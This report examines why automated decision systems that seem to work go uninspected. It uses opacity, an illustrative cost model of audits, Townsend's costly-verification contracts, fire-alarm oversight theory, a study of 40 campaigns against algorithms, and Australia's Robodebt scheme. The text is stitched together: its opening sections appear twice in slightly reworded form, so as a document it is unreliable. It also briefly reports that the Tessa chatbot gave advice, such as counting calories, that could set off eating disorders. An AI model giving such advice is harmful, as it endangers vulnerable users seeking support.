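# Why automated decision systems that appear to work go unaudited, and what prompts inspection

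## What an audit is, who pays for it and who benefits

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or strongly shapes the decisions that officials and employees make about them. Some apply fixed rules written by people, such as an income limit for a grant. Others apply a model fitted to past records, such as one that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. Public bodies use these systems to set care hours and look for benefit fraud, employers use them to sort applicants, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk.

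Many automated decision systems run for months or years before anyone outside examines how they reach their results. The outputs look reasonable, few people complain, and looking further costs money. Economists have written about when it is worthwhile to check on someone, and political scientists about how legislatures divide the work of checking. Both literatures help explain the pattern, but neither was developed for software, and they fit it imperfectly in ways that matter.

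From here on, "inspection" means any examination of how a system reaches its results. Reading the code is an inspection, and so is feeding the system made-up cases to see which details change the answer. A monthly count of approvals and refusals is not, because it covers only the results. An audit is an inspection that someone inside or outside the organisation plans in advance and carries out against stated criteria. Usage varies. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of campaigns against particular systems, uses "audit" only for tests of a system's outputs and treats questions about its design as a separate kind of investigation.

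A trigger is an event that prompts an inspection, such as a complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. An untriggered inspection happens without any earlier sign of failure, either because the system was due on a schedule or because it was drawn in a sample.

### Opacity

Inspection costs money because people usually cannot see at a glance how a system works. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three reasons for this. A company or government may keep the workings secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the system. The workings may be visible but written in code that most people cannot read. Or even a specialist may be unable to understand a learned model, because its result comes from a very large number of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a reason a person would give.

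These problems are worth distinguishing because solving one does little to solve another. A court order can end secrecy, but a claimant who receives forty pages of code and cannot read it is not much better off. Even an expert who can read the code may be unable to say why a learned model scored one person above another.

An automated system can be opaque to its operator as well as to the public. When Arkansas brought in an algorithm to set in-home care hours under Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, many disabled beneficiaries lost hours. One of them wrote to ask the state to return to human assessment. Johnson and colleagues recount that nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen. Arkansas gave the system up three years later, after a state court had invalidated it. In Jordan the obstacle was secrecy, because officials refused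 to release the poverty indicators that an algorithm used to allocate cash assistance.

### Passing a test and being right

Organisations usually test a system before they rely on it. They choose an evaluation criterion, a measurable test that the system must pass, such as an accuracy score or a ratio between the selection rates of two groups. This criterion stands in for the law, fact or purpose that determines whether a decision is correct.

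Software can pass the test set in its contract and still decide cases wrongly, as an invented example shows. A city housing office buys software to decide who qualifies for emergency help with rent. The contract requires the software to agree with experienced caseworkers in at least 95 per cent of 1,000 old cases. For years, the caseworkers had misread a rule and refused everyone who gave a shelter as their address. The 1,000 cases include 40 of these refusals, all wrong in law. The software learned from the office's files and reproduces all 40. It disagrees with the caseworkers in 30 other cases, so it agrees with them 97 per cent of the time and passes. A version that decided the 40 shelter cases correctly and changed nothing else would agree 93 per cent of the time and fail.

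Nobody here cheated. The office wanted correct decisions but could not measure correctness directly, so it measured agreement with its own staff. That measure fails wherever the staff were wrong. Running the same test on 100,000 files would make the 97 per cent figure more precise but reveal nothing about the shelters. To find the fault, somebody has to ask where the answers in the test came from, and the score alone gives them no reason to.

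Accuracy is sometimes the wrong thing to ask about. Johnson and colleagues found that critics often objected to more than malfunction, and that a more accurate system would not have resolved their objections. A surveillance tool that identifies people more reliably can still contribute to violations of their civil rights, and its accuracy score has no bearing on whether the police should have been using it.

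### What looking costs the organisation

Suppose, then, that an organisation runs a system that has passed its test and attracts few complaints. Should it inspect? The model below is an illustration made up for the purpose. It comes from no published source, and its figures do not estimate anyone's real costs. It needs seven quantities:

- p, the chance that the system has a serious fault
- d, the chance that an inspection finds the fault if there is one
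- q, the chance that the fault comes out anyway, without an inspection
- L, the organisation's loss if it does come out
- F, the cost of repair
- K, the added liability that comes from knowing
- c, the cost of the inspection

K reflects how an inspection changes the organisation's position. Before an inspection, managers can truthfully say they did not know about a fault. Afterwards, there is a dated report that a claimant's lawyer may use in court. The organisation may also have to notify and compensate the people affected.

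An inspection changes the organisation's position only if there is a fault and the inspector finds it, which happens with probability p·d. In that event the organisation escapes an expected loss of q·L, on the assumption that a repair in good time prevents the scandal altogether, but it pays F and K. So it gains from inspecting only if

p·d·(q·L − F − K) > c.

In this example, p = 0.1, d = 0.8 and q = 0.05, and the amounts in millions are L = 20, F = 2, K = 1 and c = 0.3. The expected loss from exposure, q·L, is 1, while repair and liability together come to 3. The bracket is −2, and the left-hand side is 0.08 × −2 = −0.16. The organisation would turn down even a free inspection. A more skilful inspector would make the offer less attractive, because a higher d raises the chance of finding a fault, which costs the organisation more than ignoring it.

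The calculation is different for society as a whole. Suppose the fault does 50 million of harm in total, most of it to people who wrongly lose money or care. We can leave out K, because liability mostly moves money from the organisation to the people it harmed. Society's expected gain from inspecting is then 0.08 × (50 − 2) = 3.84 million, and the inspection costs 0.3 million.

A gap between the organisation's loss and the total harm also occurs in practice. Arkansas paid $460,000 to settle with three plaintiffs whose care it had severely cut. Johnson and colleagues report that many hundreds of other beneficiaries in a similar position received nothing.

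If a complaint is serious enough that managers put the chance of a fault at 0.5 and the chance of exposure at 0.6, the bracket becomes 12 − 3 = 9. The organisation's own gain is then 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 million, so it audits the system. The complaint has changed both estimates, and it is useful to consider the two changes separately.

| What has changed | p | q | Organisation's expected gain, before paying c (millions) | Does it inspect at c = 0.3? |
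|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.16 | No |
| A fault seems likelier and exposure seems likelier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.60 | Yes |
| Only a fault seems likelier | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.80 | No |
| Only exposure seems likelier | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | Yes |

Managers who privately suspect a fault, but expect nobody else to notice it, have even less reason to look than they did before they suspected it. They become more willing to look when they think the fault might be exposed. If organisations behave roughly this way, a quiet letter of complaint may discourage an audit, while a front-page story containing the same evidence may prompt one.

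Deliberate ignorance means choosing not to find something out because knowing it would be costly, and New York City's law on hiring algorithms may have given employers a reason to practise it. Forgiving the added liability, K, would not be enough to prompt an inspection in this example, because the bracket is still −1 when K is zero. Raising penalties would work only if the increase were very large. With q at 0.05, the organisation would choose to inspect only if L exceeded 135 million, which is almost seven times its present level and well above the harm itself.

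The people who would benefit from an inspection have little reason to pay for it individually. If the harm of 50 million falls evenly on 10,000 people, each of them loses 5,000. None of them will spend 300,000 to find out why, and organising the other 9,999 takes a lot of work. Outsiders also pay more than the operator would, because they have to fight for access. In Idaho, where an algorithm had cut the budgets of Medicaid beneficiaries, their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement, according to Johnson and colleagues.

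Opacity affects several quantities in the model. Secrecy lowers q, since fewer people are in a position to notice a fault. Code that few can read, or a decision model that even specialists cannot explain, raises c and lowers d. An organisation also has some control over these quantities, although the model treats them as fixed. It can spend on secrecy instead of inspection, or hire an inspector who will not look too hard. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this last danger.

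The model fits some faults badly. A bank whose software approves bad borrowers loses money even if no journalist reports the fault, so it has a strong reason to investigate. The argument is strongest where the person the decision is about bears the loss from an error. The model also leaves out conscience. Many engineers and officials want their systems to be right and would spend some money to make them so, but they have to persuade an organisation for which, on figures like these, an audit costs more than it saves.

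### Why a lender can stop looking

Economists have proved a version of the argument for inspecting only when something has visibly gone wrong. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) sought to explain why so many contracts do not depend on information that seems relevant. For example, a closely held firm that issues a bond promises a fixed payment whatever its project earns, even though a payment that varied with earnings would spread the risk better. His explanation was that earnings are expensive to check.

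His basic model has two parties. One, say a firm, has an uncertain income that only the firm can see. The other, say a lender, can learn the figure only through an audit, which uses up resources but always reveals the truth. Before the income arrives, the two agree on what the firm will pay in each case and which cases will be audited.

If the payment differed between two levels of income that nobody would audit, the firm would report whichever level carried the smaller payment. The payment must therefore be the same whenever there is no audit. For the firm to submit to an audit when the contract calls for one, its payment in that case plus the cost of the audit must be less than this fixed sum. Under further assumptions about attitudes to risk and the cost of checking, Townsend showed that the best such contract requires audits only when earnings fall below some level. The firm then defaults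 and is audited, and otherwise it pays the fixed sum without an audit. Insurance with a deductible works in a similar way, because the policyholder absorbs small losses without filing a claim and the insurer doesn't check them.

If a firm owes a lender 110, the lender receives 110 whether the firm earns 130 or 400. Finding out which it earned would cost money and would not change what the lender can collect. If the firm earns only 70, it cannot pay in full, and the true figure matters because it determines how much the lender can recover.

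I do not think this reasoning carries over to automated decisions. It would treat a complaint as equivalent to a default, so an agency that received no complaints would be like a lender who had been repaid, and would have sound economic reasons not to investigate.

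## What an audit is, who pays for it and who benefits

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or strongly shapes the decisions that officials and employees make about them. Some apply fixed rules, such as an income limit for a grant. Others use a model fitted to past records, for example to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Public bodies use these systems to set care hours and look for benefit fraud, employers use them to sort applicants, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk.

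Many automated decision systems run for months or years before anyone outside examines how they reach their results. The outputs look reasonable, few people complain, and looking further costs money. Economists have studied when it is worth checking on someone, and political scientists have studied how legislatures divide the work of checking. Both bodies of research help explain why systems go unexamined, though neither was developed with software in mind, and there are important differences in how well they apply to it.

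In this report, an inspection is any examination of how a system reaches its results. Reading the code is an inspection, and so is feeding the system made-up cases to see which details change the answer. A monthly count of approvals and refusals is not, because it covers only the results. An audit is an inspection that someone inside or outside the organisation plans in advance and carries out against stated criteria. Usage varies. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of campaigns against particular systems, uses "audit" only for tests of a system's outputs and treats questions about its design as a separate kind of investigation.

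A trigger is an event that prompts an inspection, such as a complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. An untriggered inspection happens because the system came up on a schedule or in a sample, not because of an earlier sign of failure.

### Opacity

Inspection would cost little if people could easily see how a system works, but they usually can't. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three reasons. A company or government may keep the workings secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the system. The code may be open to view, but most people cannot read it. Or even a specialist may be unable to understand a learned model, because its result comes from a very large number of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a reason that a person would give.

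Solving one of these problems does little to solve another. A court order can end secrecy, but a claimant who can't read code gains little from receiving forty pages of it. An expert who can read the code may still be unable to say why a learned model scored one person above another.

An automated system can be opaque to its operator as well as to the public. When Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set in-home care hours under Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, many disabled beneficiaries lost hours. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. As Johnson and colleagues recount, nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen. Arkansas abandoned the system three years later, after a state court had invalidated it. In Jordan, the obstacle was secrecy. Officials refused to release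 the poverty indicators that an algorithm used to allocate cash assistance.

### Passing a test and being right

Organisations often test a system before relying on it. They choose an evaluation criterion, a measurable test the system must pass, such as an accuracy score or a ratio between two groups' selection rates. Passing this test does not guarantee that the system's decisions are correct, meaning right according to the law, facts or purpose that the criterion stands in for.

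An invented example shows how software can pass its test while deciding cases wrongly. A city housing office buys software to decide who qualifies for emergency help with rent. The contract requires the software to match the decisions of experienced caseworkers in at least 95 per cent of 1,000 old cases. But for years the caseworkers had misread a rule and refused everyone who gave a shelter as their address. The 1,000 cases include 40 of these refusals, all of them wrong in law. The software was trained on the same office's files and reproduces all 40. It differs from the caseworkers in 30 other cases, so it matches them 97 per cent of the time and passes. A version that decided the 40 shelter cases correctly and changed nothing else would match them 93 per cent of the time and fail.

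Nobody in this example cheated. The office wanted right decisions but could not measure them directly, so it measured agreement with its own staff, which is a poor substitute wherever the staff were wrong. Running the same test on 100,000 files would make the 97 per cent figure more precise but would not uncover the fault involving the shelters. To find it, somebody has to ask where the test's answers came from, and nobody has a reason to ask when the score is good.

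Johnson and colleagues found that critics often objected to more than malfunction, and that a more accurate system would not have met their objections. A surveillance tool that identifies people more reliably can still contribute to violations of their civil rights, so its accuracy doesn't settle whether the police should use it.

### What looking costs the organisation

Suppose, then, that an organisation runs a system that has passed its test and attracts few complaints. Should it inspect? The model below is an illustration made up for the purpose. It comes from no published source, and its figures do not estimate anyone's real costs. It needs seven quantities:

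- p, the chance that the system has a serious fault
- d, the chance that an inspection finds the fault if there is one
- q, the chance that the fault comes out anyway, without an inspection
- L, the organisation's loss if it does come out
- F, the cost of repair
- K, the added liability that comes from knowing
- c, the cost of the inspection

K reflects the consequences of having a fault on record. Before an inspection, managers can truthfully say they did not know about it. A dated report removes that defence, and a claimant's lawyer may later quote it in court. The organisation may also have to tell the people affected and compensate them.

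An inspection changes the organisation's position only if there is a fault and the inspector finds it, which happens with probability p·d. In that event the organisation escapes an expected loss of q·L, on the assumption that a repair in good time prevents the scandal altogether, but it pays F and K. So it gains from inspecting only if

p·d·(q·L − F − K) > c.

If p = 0.1, d = 0.8, q = 0.05 and, in millions, L = 20, F = 2, K = 1 and c = 0.3, then the expected loss from exposure, q·L, is 1 million, while repair and liability together cost 3 million. The expected gain from an inspection, before subtracting its cost c, is p·d·(q·L − F − K) = 0.08 × (1 − 3) = −0.16 million. The organisation would therefore turn down even a free inspection. A more skilful inspector would make the offer less attractive, because a higher d raises the chance of finding a fault that costs more to know about than to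 ignore.

The calculation is different for society as a whole. Suppose the fault does 50 million of harm in total, mostly to people who wrongly lose money or care. Liability, K, drops out of the calculation because it mostly moves money from the organisation to the people it harmed. Society's expected gain from an inspection is then 0.08 × (50 − 2) = 3.84 million, before subtracting the inspection's cost of 0.3 million.

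Real cases show a similar gap between what the organisation pays and what people lose. Arkansas paid $460,000 to settle with three plaintiffs whose care it had severely cut. Johnson and colleagues report that hundreds of other beneficiaries in a similar position received nothing.

Suppose a complaint arrives that is serious enough for managers to put the chance of a fault at 0.5 and the chance of exposure at 0.6. The bracket becomes 12 − 3 = 9, and the organisation's own gain is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 million, so it audits the system. The complaint has raised both probabilities, and the two increases have quite different effects.

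| What has changed | p | q | Organisation's expected gain, before paying c (millions) | Does it inspect at c = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.16 | No |
| A fault and its exposure both seem likelier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.60 | Yes |
| Only a fault seems likelier | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.80 | No |
| Only exposure seems likelier | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | Yes |

Managers who privately suspect a fault but expect nobody else to notice have even less reason to inspect the system than they had before they suspected it. The prospect of exposure is what prompts them to look. If organisations behave roughly this way, a quiet letter of complaint may make an inspection less likely, while a front-page story with the same evidence may make one more likely.

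Deliberate ignorance is choosing not to find something out because knowing it would be costly, and New York City's law on hiring algorithms may have given employers a reason to practise it. Forgiving the added liability would not be enough in this example, because the bracket is still −1 when K is zero. With q at 0.05, larger penalties would lead the organisation to inspect only if L exceeded 135 million, which is almost seven times its present level and well above the harm itself.

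The people who would benefit from an audit are unlikely to pay for it themselves. If the harm of 50 million falls evenly on 10,000 people, each loses 5,000. None of them will spend 300,000 to find out why, and organising the other 9,999 to share the bill takes a lot of work. An audit may also cost outsiders more than it would cost the operator, because outsiders have to fight for access. In Idaho, where an algorithm had cut the budgets of Medicaid beneficiaries, their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement, according to Johnson and colleagues.

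Opacity affects several of the model's quantities. Secrecy lowers q, since fewer people can notice a fault. Code that few can read, or a system that even specialists cannot explain, raises c and lowers d. These quantities are fixed in the model, but in practice an organisation has some control over them. It can spend on secrecy instead of inspection. It can also hire an inspector who will not look closely, a danger that researchers examined in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

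The model fits some faults badly. A bank whose software approves bad borrowers loses money even if no journalist reports the fault, so it has a strong reason to investigate. The argument is strongest where an error harms the person the decision is about rather than the organisation. The model also leaves out conscience. Many engineers and officials want their systems to be right and would spend some money to make them so, but they have to persuade an organisation for which, on figures like these, an audit costs more than it saves.

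### Why a lender can stop looking

There is a reasonable argument for inspecting only when something has visibly gone wrong, and economics has a proof of one version of it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) tries to explain why so many contracts don't depend on information that seems plainly relevant. For example, a closely held firm that issues a bond promises a fixed payment whatever its project earns, even though a payment that varied with earnings could spread the risk better. Townsend's explanation is that earnings are expensive to check.

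His basic model has two parties. One, say a firm, has an uncertain income that only it can see. The other, say a lender, can learn the figure only through an audit, which uses up resources but always reveals the truth. Before the income arrives, the two agree on what the firm will pay in each case and which cases the lender will audit.

The payment has to be the same at every income level that goes unaudited, because if it varied, the firm would pay the smaller amount. The firm will ask for an audit when the contract calls for one only if its payment in that event, plus the cost of the audit, is less than this fixed sum. Townsend showed that, under further assumptions about attitudes to risk and the cost of checking, the best such contract has the firm default and undergo an audit when its income falls below some level, and otherwise pay the fixed sum without an audit. Insurance with a deductible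 works in a similar way, since the policyholder absorbs small losses without filing a claim and the insurer doesn't check them.

Suppose a firm owes a lender 110. The lender receives 110 whether the firm earns 130 or 400, so it has no reason to pay to find out which. If the firm earns 70, it cannot repay in full, and the true figure matters because it determines how much the lender can recover.

A lender can reasonably inspect a borrower only after a default, but this reasoning does not justify an agency in checking automated decisions only after a complaint. The lender wanted repayment and can count it, so he loses nothing by not knowing more about a solvent firm. An applicant for a benefit wanted a correct decision, as did the public on the applicant's behalf. A plausible letter of refusal does not prove that the decision was correct, since wrong and right refusals look the same on paper.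 If a wrong refusal draws no complaint and the agency never checks it, the mistake may cost the applicant a year's rent.

Another difference is that in Townsend's model somebody always knows the truth, and the contract gives that party a reason to reveal it. A firm that falsely claims to be solvent has to pay 110 to keep up the claim. With an opaque decision system, perhaps nobody knows the truth, because the operator has not looked and each applicant has seen only one result. An operator who announces that the system is working well also pays nothing to do so, whether or not it is true.

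Townsend also found a weakness in the rule of auditing every default. If a firm's earnings can be either high or low, and the lender checks every report of low earnings, a firm that falsely reports low earnings is certain to be caught and may lose everything. That threat is stronger than it needs to be, so the lender can check only some of the reports, chosen at random, and still make lying unattractive while saving the cost of the other audits. Townsend called this a major criticism of the fixed rule, and observed that government agencies vary the timing of bank audits and reportedly choose some tax audits at random.

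In Townsend's example, the lender audits a random selection of the firms that report trouble, which shows that inspectors can keep people honest without examining everything. The lender still doesn't audit borrowers who pay, so the result doesn't support spot checks on them. It leaves them alone because repayment has settled their cases, a reason that doesn't apply to automated decisions.

### Patrols and alarms

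After a legislature passes laws, it has to find out whether government agencies follow them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named two ways of doing this, and political scientists still use the names. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature looks for violations itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe patrols as centralised, active, direct and costly work that includes reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, the legislature sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, and it steps in when a citizen or group objects. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes this as the oversight that happens when something has gone really wrong, usually with news coverage.

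Legislators have reason to prefer fire alarms, mainly because other people pay for them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) defines a fire alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that reaches the overseer free or nearly free. It attributes to McCubbins and Schwartz the argument that private interests report an agency's disobedience, so Congress does not have to monitor the agency itself. A legislator who seems to be neglecting oversight may therefore be doing it efficiently. An agency that expects an alarm may also behave well enough that nobody has to sound one. Alarms also appeal to legislators politically, because a member of Congress gains most from stepping in when a constituent has asked for help.

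This is a persuasive account of why overseers tend to wait for an alarm, though Congress also carries out a good deal of oversight without one. Many regulators have the same tendency. When a regulator acts mainly on reports of problems, this is usually called complaint-driven enforcement.

Whether it works to wait for an alarm depends on who has to raise it. Hall and Miler (2008) read McCubbins and Schwartz as claiming that disaffected interests will "invariably" do so. That may be close to the truth for a trade association with staff lawyers and a published regulation to object to, but it is a poor assumption about a job applicant rejected by software. She may not know that software was involved, and she has seen only her own result, so she cannot tell whether people like her fare worse than others.

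Even people who know about a system complain only about decisions that go against them. Cameron and Gordon, drawing on a 2003 analysis by the economist Canice Prendergast, compare this to students who protest to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but keep quiet when the mark is too high. Clients of an agency likewise object when it denies them a benefit but not when it grants one, whether or not they deserve it. An absence of complaints is therefore no evidence about errors in the client's favour.

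An alarm can also fail because nobody believes it. Cameron and Gordon cite work on the American courts which suggests that a judge who dissents too readily to draw the Supreme Court's attention may teach the Court to ignore her. In their own analysis of elections, a challenger's accusation can be very informative to voters if they can verify it very easily. Otherwise the accused politician calls it fake and many voters disregard the accusation.

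Opaque systems meet this condition poorly. If a claimant writes that her score must be wrong, the agency cannot confirm or dismiss her complaint without examining the calculation, and relying on alarms was supposed to avoid that expense.

The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States offered a chatbot called Tessa to people with worries about eating and weight. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice, such as counting calories, that could set off an eating disorder. Johnson and colleagues report that a vice-president of the association accused the activist of lying, then withdrew the accusation after other users protested, and that the association announced within two days of the post that it would shut Tessa down. The activist had screenshots of the conversation, whereas a person who receives a letter of refusal has nothing comparable to show.

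Even a credible alarm does not guarantee a response. In *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, Bellodi matched 13 million public comments on proposed regulations to places and found that members of Congress respond to them selectively. The theory explains well why an overseer prefers to wait for complaints, but it gives much less reason to expect them from the people with the strongest grievances.

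### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Some evidence on what prompts scrutiny in practice comes from Johnson and colleagues, who assembled 40 cases in which people had called on an organisation to abandon an algorithm or the organisation had already done so. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States. The systems ranged from chatbots to tools for policing, hiring and allocating benefits. In 24 cases the organisation, a court or a legislature had ended the system's use. That count is generous because it treats a product bought by many police departments as abandoned if at least one place dropped it.

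The researchers built a timeline for each case from news reports, court papers and other public records, and sorted the events into six phases. The first is discovery, when something previously unknown about the system becomes public. In diagnosis, critics gather evidence, and in dissemination they spread it. Dialogue is the exchange between critics and the system's owners, and decision is the choice to repair the system, abandon it or keep using it. The last phase, death, covers winding the system down and any attempt to make amends. Real cases skip phases and return to earlier ones.

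Discovery is the phase relevant to what prompts inspection, and it took two forms. In some cases, the public learned that a system existed. Pittsburgh began a predictive-policing pilot in February 2017 without telling residents, who found out in October 2018, when researchers published a paper evaluating it. In other cases, people already knew about the system and learned that it was harmful or might be. Jordan launched its cash-assistance algorithm in May 2019. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents about it in October 2021, and the system was still running when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

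Visibility made a large difference to what followed. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press ran a story about it, and the department decided to stop two weeks later. Systems in consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know of them. This is roughly what the inspection model predicts, since a story in the national press raises q overnight. However, Johnson and colleagues were looking for common themes in timelines, which cannot show how much any one factor contributed. They also suspect that organisations had motives that never reached the public record, such as pressure from shareholders.

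In a few cases, scrutiny came before any failure. Missouri published its plans for a home-care algorithm before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers then worked with home care nurses, who filled in assessments, to estimate the algorithm's effect on 1,200 patients. Owners who gave this kind of public notice sometimes dropped the system before it could hurt anyone.

The 40 cases do not establish that complaints and press coverage are what bring down bad systems, because of how the cases were collected. Johnson and colleagues searched databases of reported incidents, the research literature and the web, asked experts for more, and kept cases with enough public documentation to support a timeline. They do not claim that the list is comprehensive. A fault that nobody noticed produces no incident report and no campaign, so even a longer search could not have found it.

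We therefore can't use 24 out of 40 to estimate, even roughly, how often organisations abandon faulty systems. Johnson and colleagues report that many harmful systems ran for months or years before the public learned of them, but known cases are also a poor guide to the usual delay. Suppose 100 faulty systems start on the same day. Within two years outsiders have noticed the faults in ten of them, after an average of one year, and the other 90 are still running unnoticed. Someone who collects the known cases will report that faults take about a year to surface. Choosing well-documented cases probably also exaggerates the role of the press, because press coverage is much of what makes a case well documented.

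More cases of the same kind would not help, for the same reason that more of the housing office's old files would not have revealed its mistake about shelters. To learn how many systems that draw no complaints are faulty, somebody has to inspect some of them, chosen by schedule or at random.

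## Robodebt: years of complaints before the calculation itself was examined

Even thousands of complaints do not always lead to an inspection. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated calculation to tell hundreds of thousands of people that it had overpaid their welfare benefits and wanted the money back. Many owed nothing. Charities, journalists and some of the government's own staff objected early, and several identified the exact fault. The government stopped relying on the calculation in November 2019, almost three years after the first large wave of complaints.

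Most Australians know the scheme as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. The law blog barnoldlaw reprinted the report's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) covers the report's chapters in more detail.

### How the calculation produced a debt

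Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can receive the full payment for that fortnight, however much they earned earlier in the year. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency within the Department of Human Services. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each worker, often as a single sum for the year.

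Human Services had compared these records for years. When they disagreed, compliance officers picked out the files most likely to contain a large overpayment, about 20,000 a year, and asked employers for exact pay records where they needed them. Robodebt removed most of this work and applied to 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three target years alone. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the steps in a slightly different order from the royal commission, but in outline they were these:

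1. The software compared the income in the tax records with the income that the recipient had reported.
2. If the two disagreed, Human Services asked the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the tax figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often all 26 fortnights of the year.
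4. The software treated this average as the recipient's real income, recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and recorded any excess as a debt. Human Services could add a 10 per cent penalty.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports zero income each time. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year, and the software spreads this evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, which makes her 13 reports look false.

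Suppose a hypothetical benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by $450. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty, although she actually owes nothing.

The mistake would not show in the yearly total, because 13 payments of $2,000 and 26 payments of $1,000 both add up to $26,000. If Human Services asked her online to confirm that she had earned that amount, she would truthfully say yes, and her answer would produce the debt. The royal commission found that people had confirmed their yearly earnings this way without any warning of what would follow.

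Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, officers used it occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their pay was steady. Under Robodebt, the software used it without anyone having checked whether the person's pay was steady.

Recipients could escape a debt by proving what they had earned, but some had to find payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The designers had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters because they wanted people to respond online and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

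### What officials knew before the launch

The Department of Human Services designed the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014, Social Services' in-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Its policy staff gave a similar warning and added that the resulting debts might be wrong.

Human Services had evidence that debts calculated by averaging would be wrong. According to the summary by the Attorney-General's Department, an analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of these debts differed from the amounts that staff had worked out by hand. Averaging hardly ever gave the right answer, but the percentage doesn't measure how much money was at stake, because it counts small differences along with large ones.

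In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that they should develop it and work on the necessary legislation. By early March the papers no longer mentioned the need for legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that there would be no change in how officials assessed income or calculated overpayments.

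The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while this proposal was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison.

The expected savings help to explain why officials were so reluctant to return to the legal question. In its 2015 budget, the government expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. (All sums in this case are in Australian dollars.) Anyone who showed that averaging was unlawful would also have shown that the expected savings did not exist. In the inspection model, losing those savings raised F, the cost of repair, so high that hardly any organisation would want to inspect the system.

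Human Services had another warning in May and June 2015, when it contacted 2,600 people in a trial and about 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Since the software used averaging when people did not respond, the trial implied that it would calculate most debts this way. Staff drafted a paper on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it from going to her. The royal commission thought either that she had heard the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, or that her staff were afraid to bring her bad news.

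### What the complaints changed

In September 2016 Human Services moved from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By December the press was carrying many reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister for human services, pointing out that averaging produced errors because it ignored what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

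This was the kind of fire alarm that theories of oversight describe. A reputable national organisation had made a precise complaint during heavy press coverage, and the complaint was easy to verify with a few payslips.

The complaints led to changes in the process around the calculation. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had staff carry out a manual step before the software averaged anyone's income. From February to August 2017, the department also suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but had not started or finished their review. The royal commission accepted that Tudge partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he did nothing about averaging itself or about making recipients disprove their debts.

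Much of the public argument also concerned figures that did not measure how many debts were wrong. Human Services announced that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics replied that this meant a 20 per cent error rate. A letter to the woman in the example would have counted among the successful 80 per cent, because it would have ended in a debt. The department's figures for 27 January 2017 were more revealing, showing that 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

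People who spoke out took a risk. The royal commission found that Tudge used information about recipients in the media to distract from and discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. By July 2017 he also knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. Neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole in response to such deaths.

### The Ombudsman's inspection

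In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, examined the scheme on his own initiative, including whether it complied with the law. This was the first inspection by anyone outside the two departments.

Social Services officials met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. They then asked for another opinion from one of the lawyers who had written that advice. This time she advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, when a recipient had failed to supply information, but she cited no statute or case to support this. The royal commission found that a colleague had pressured her.

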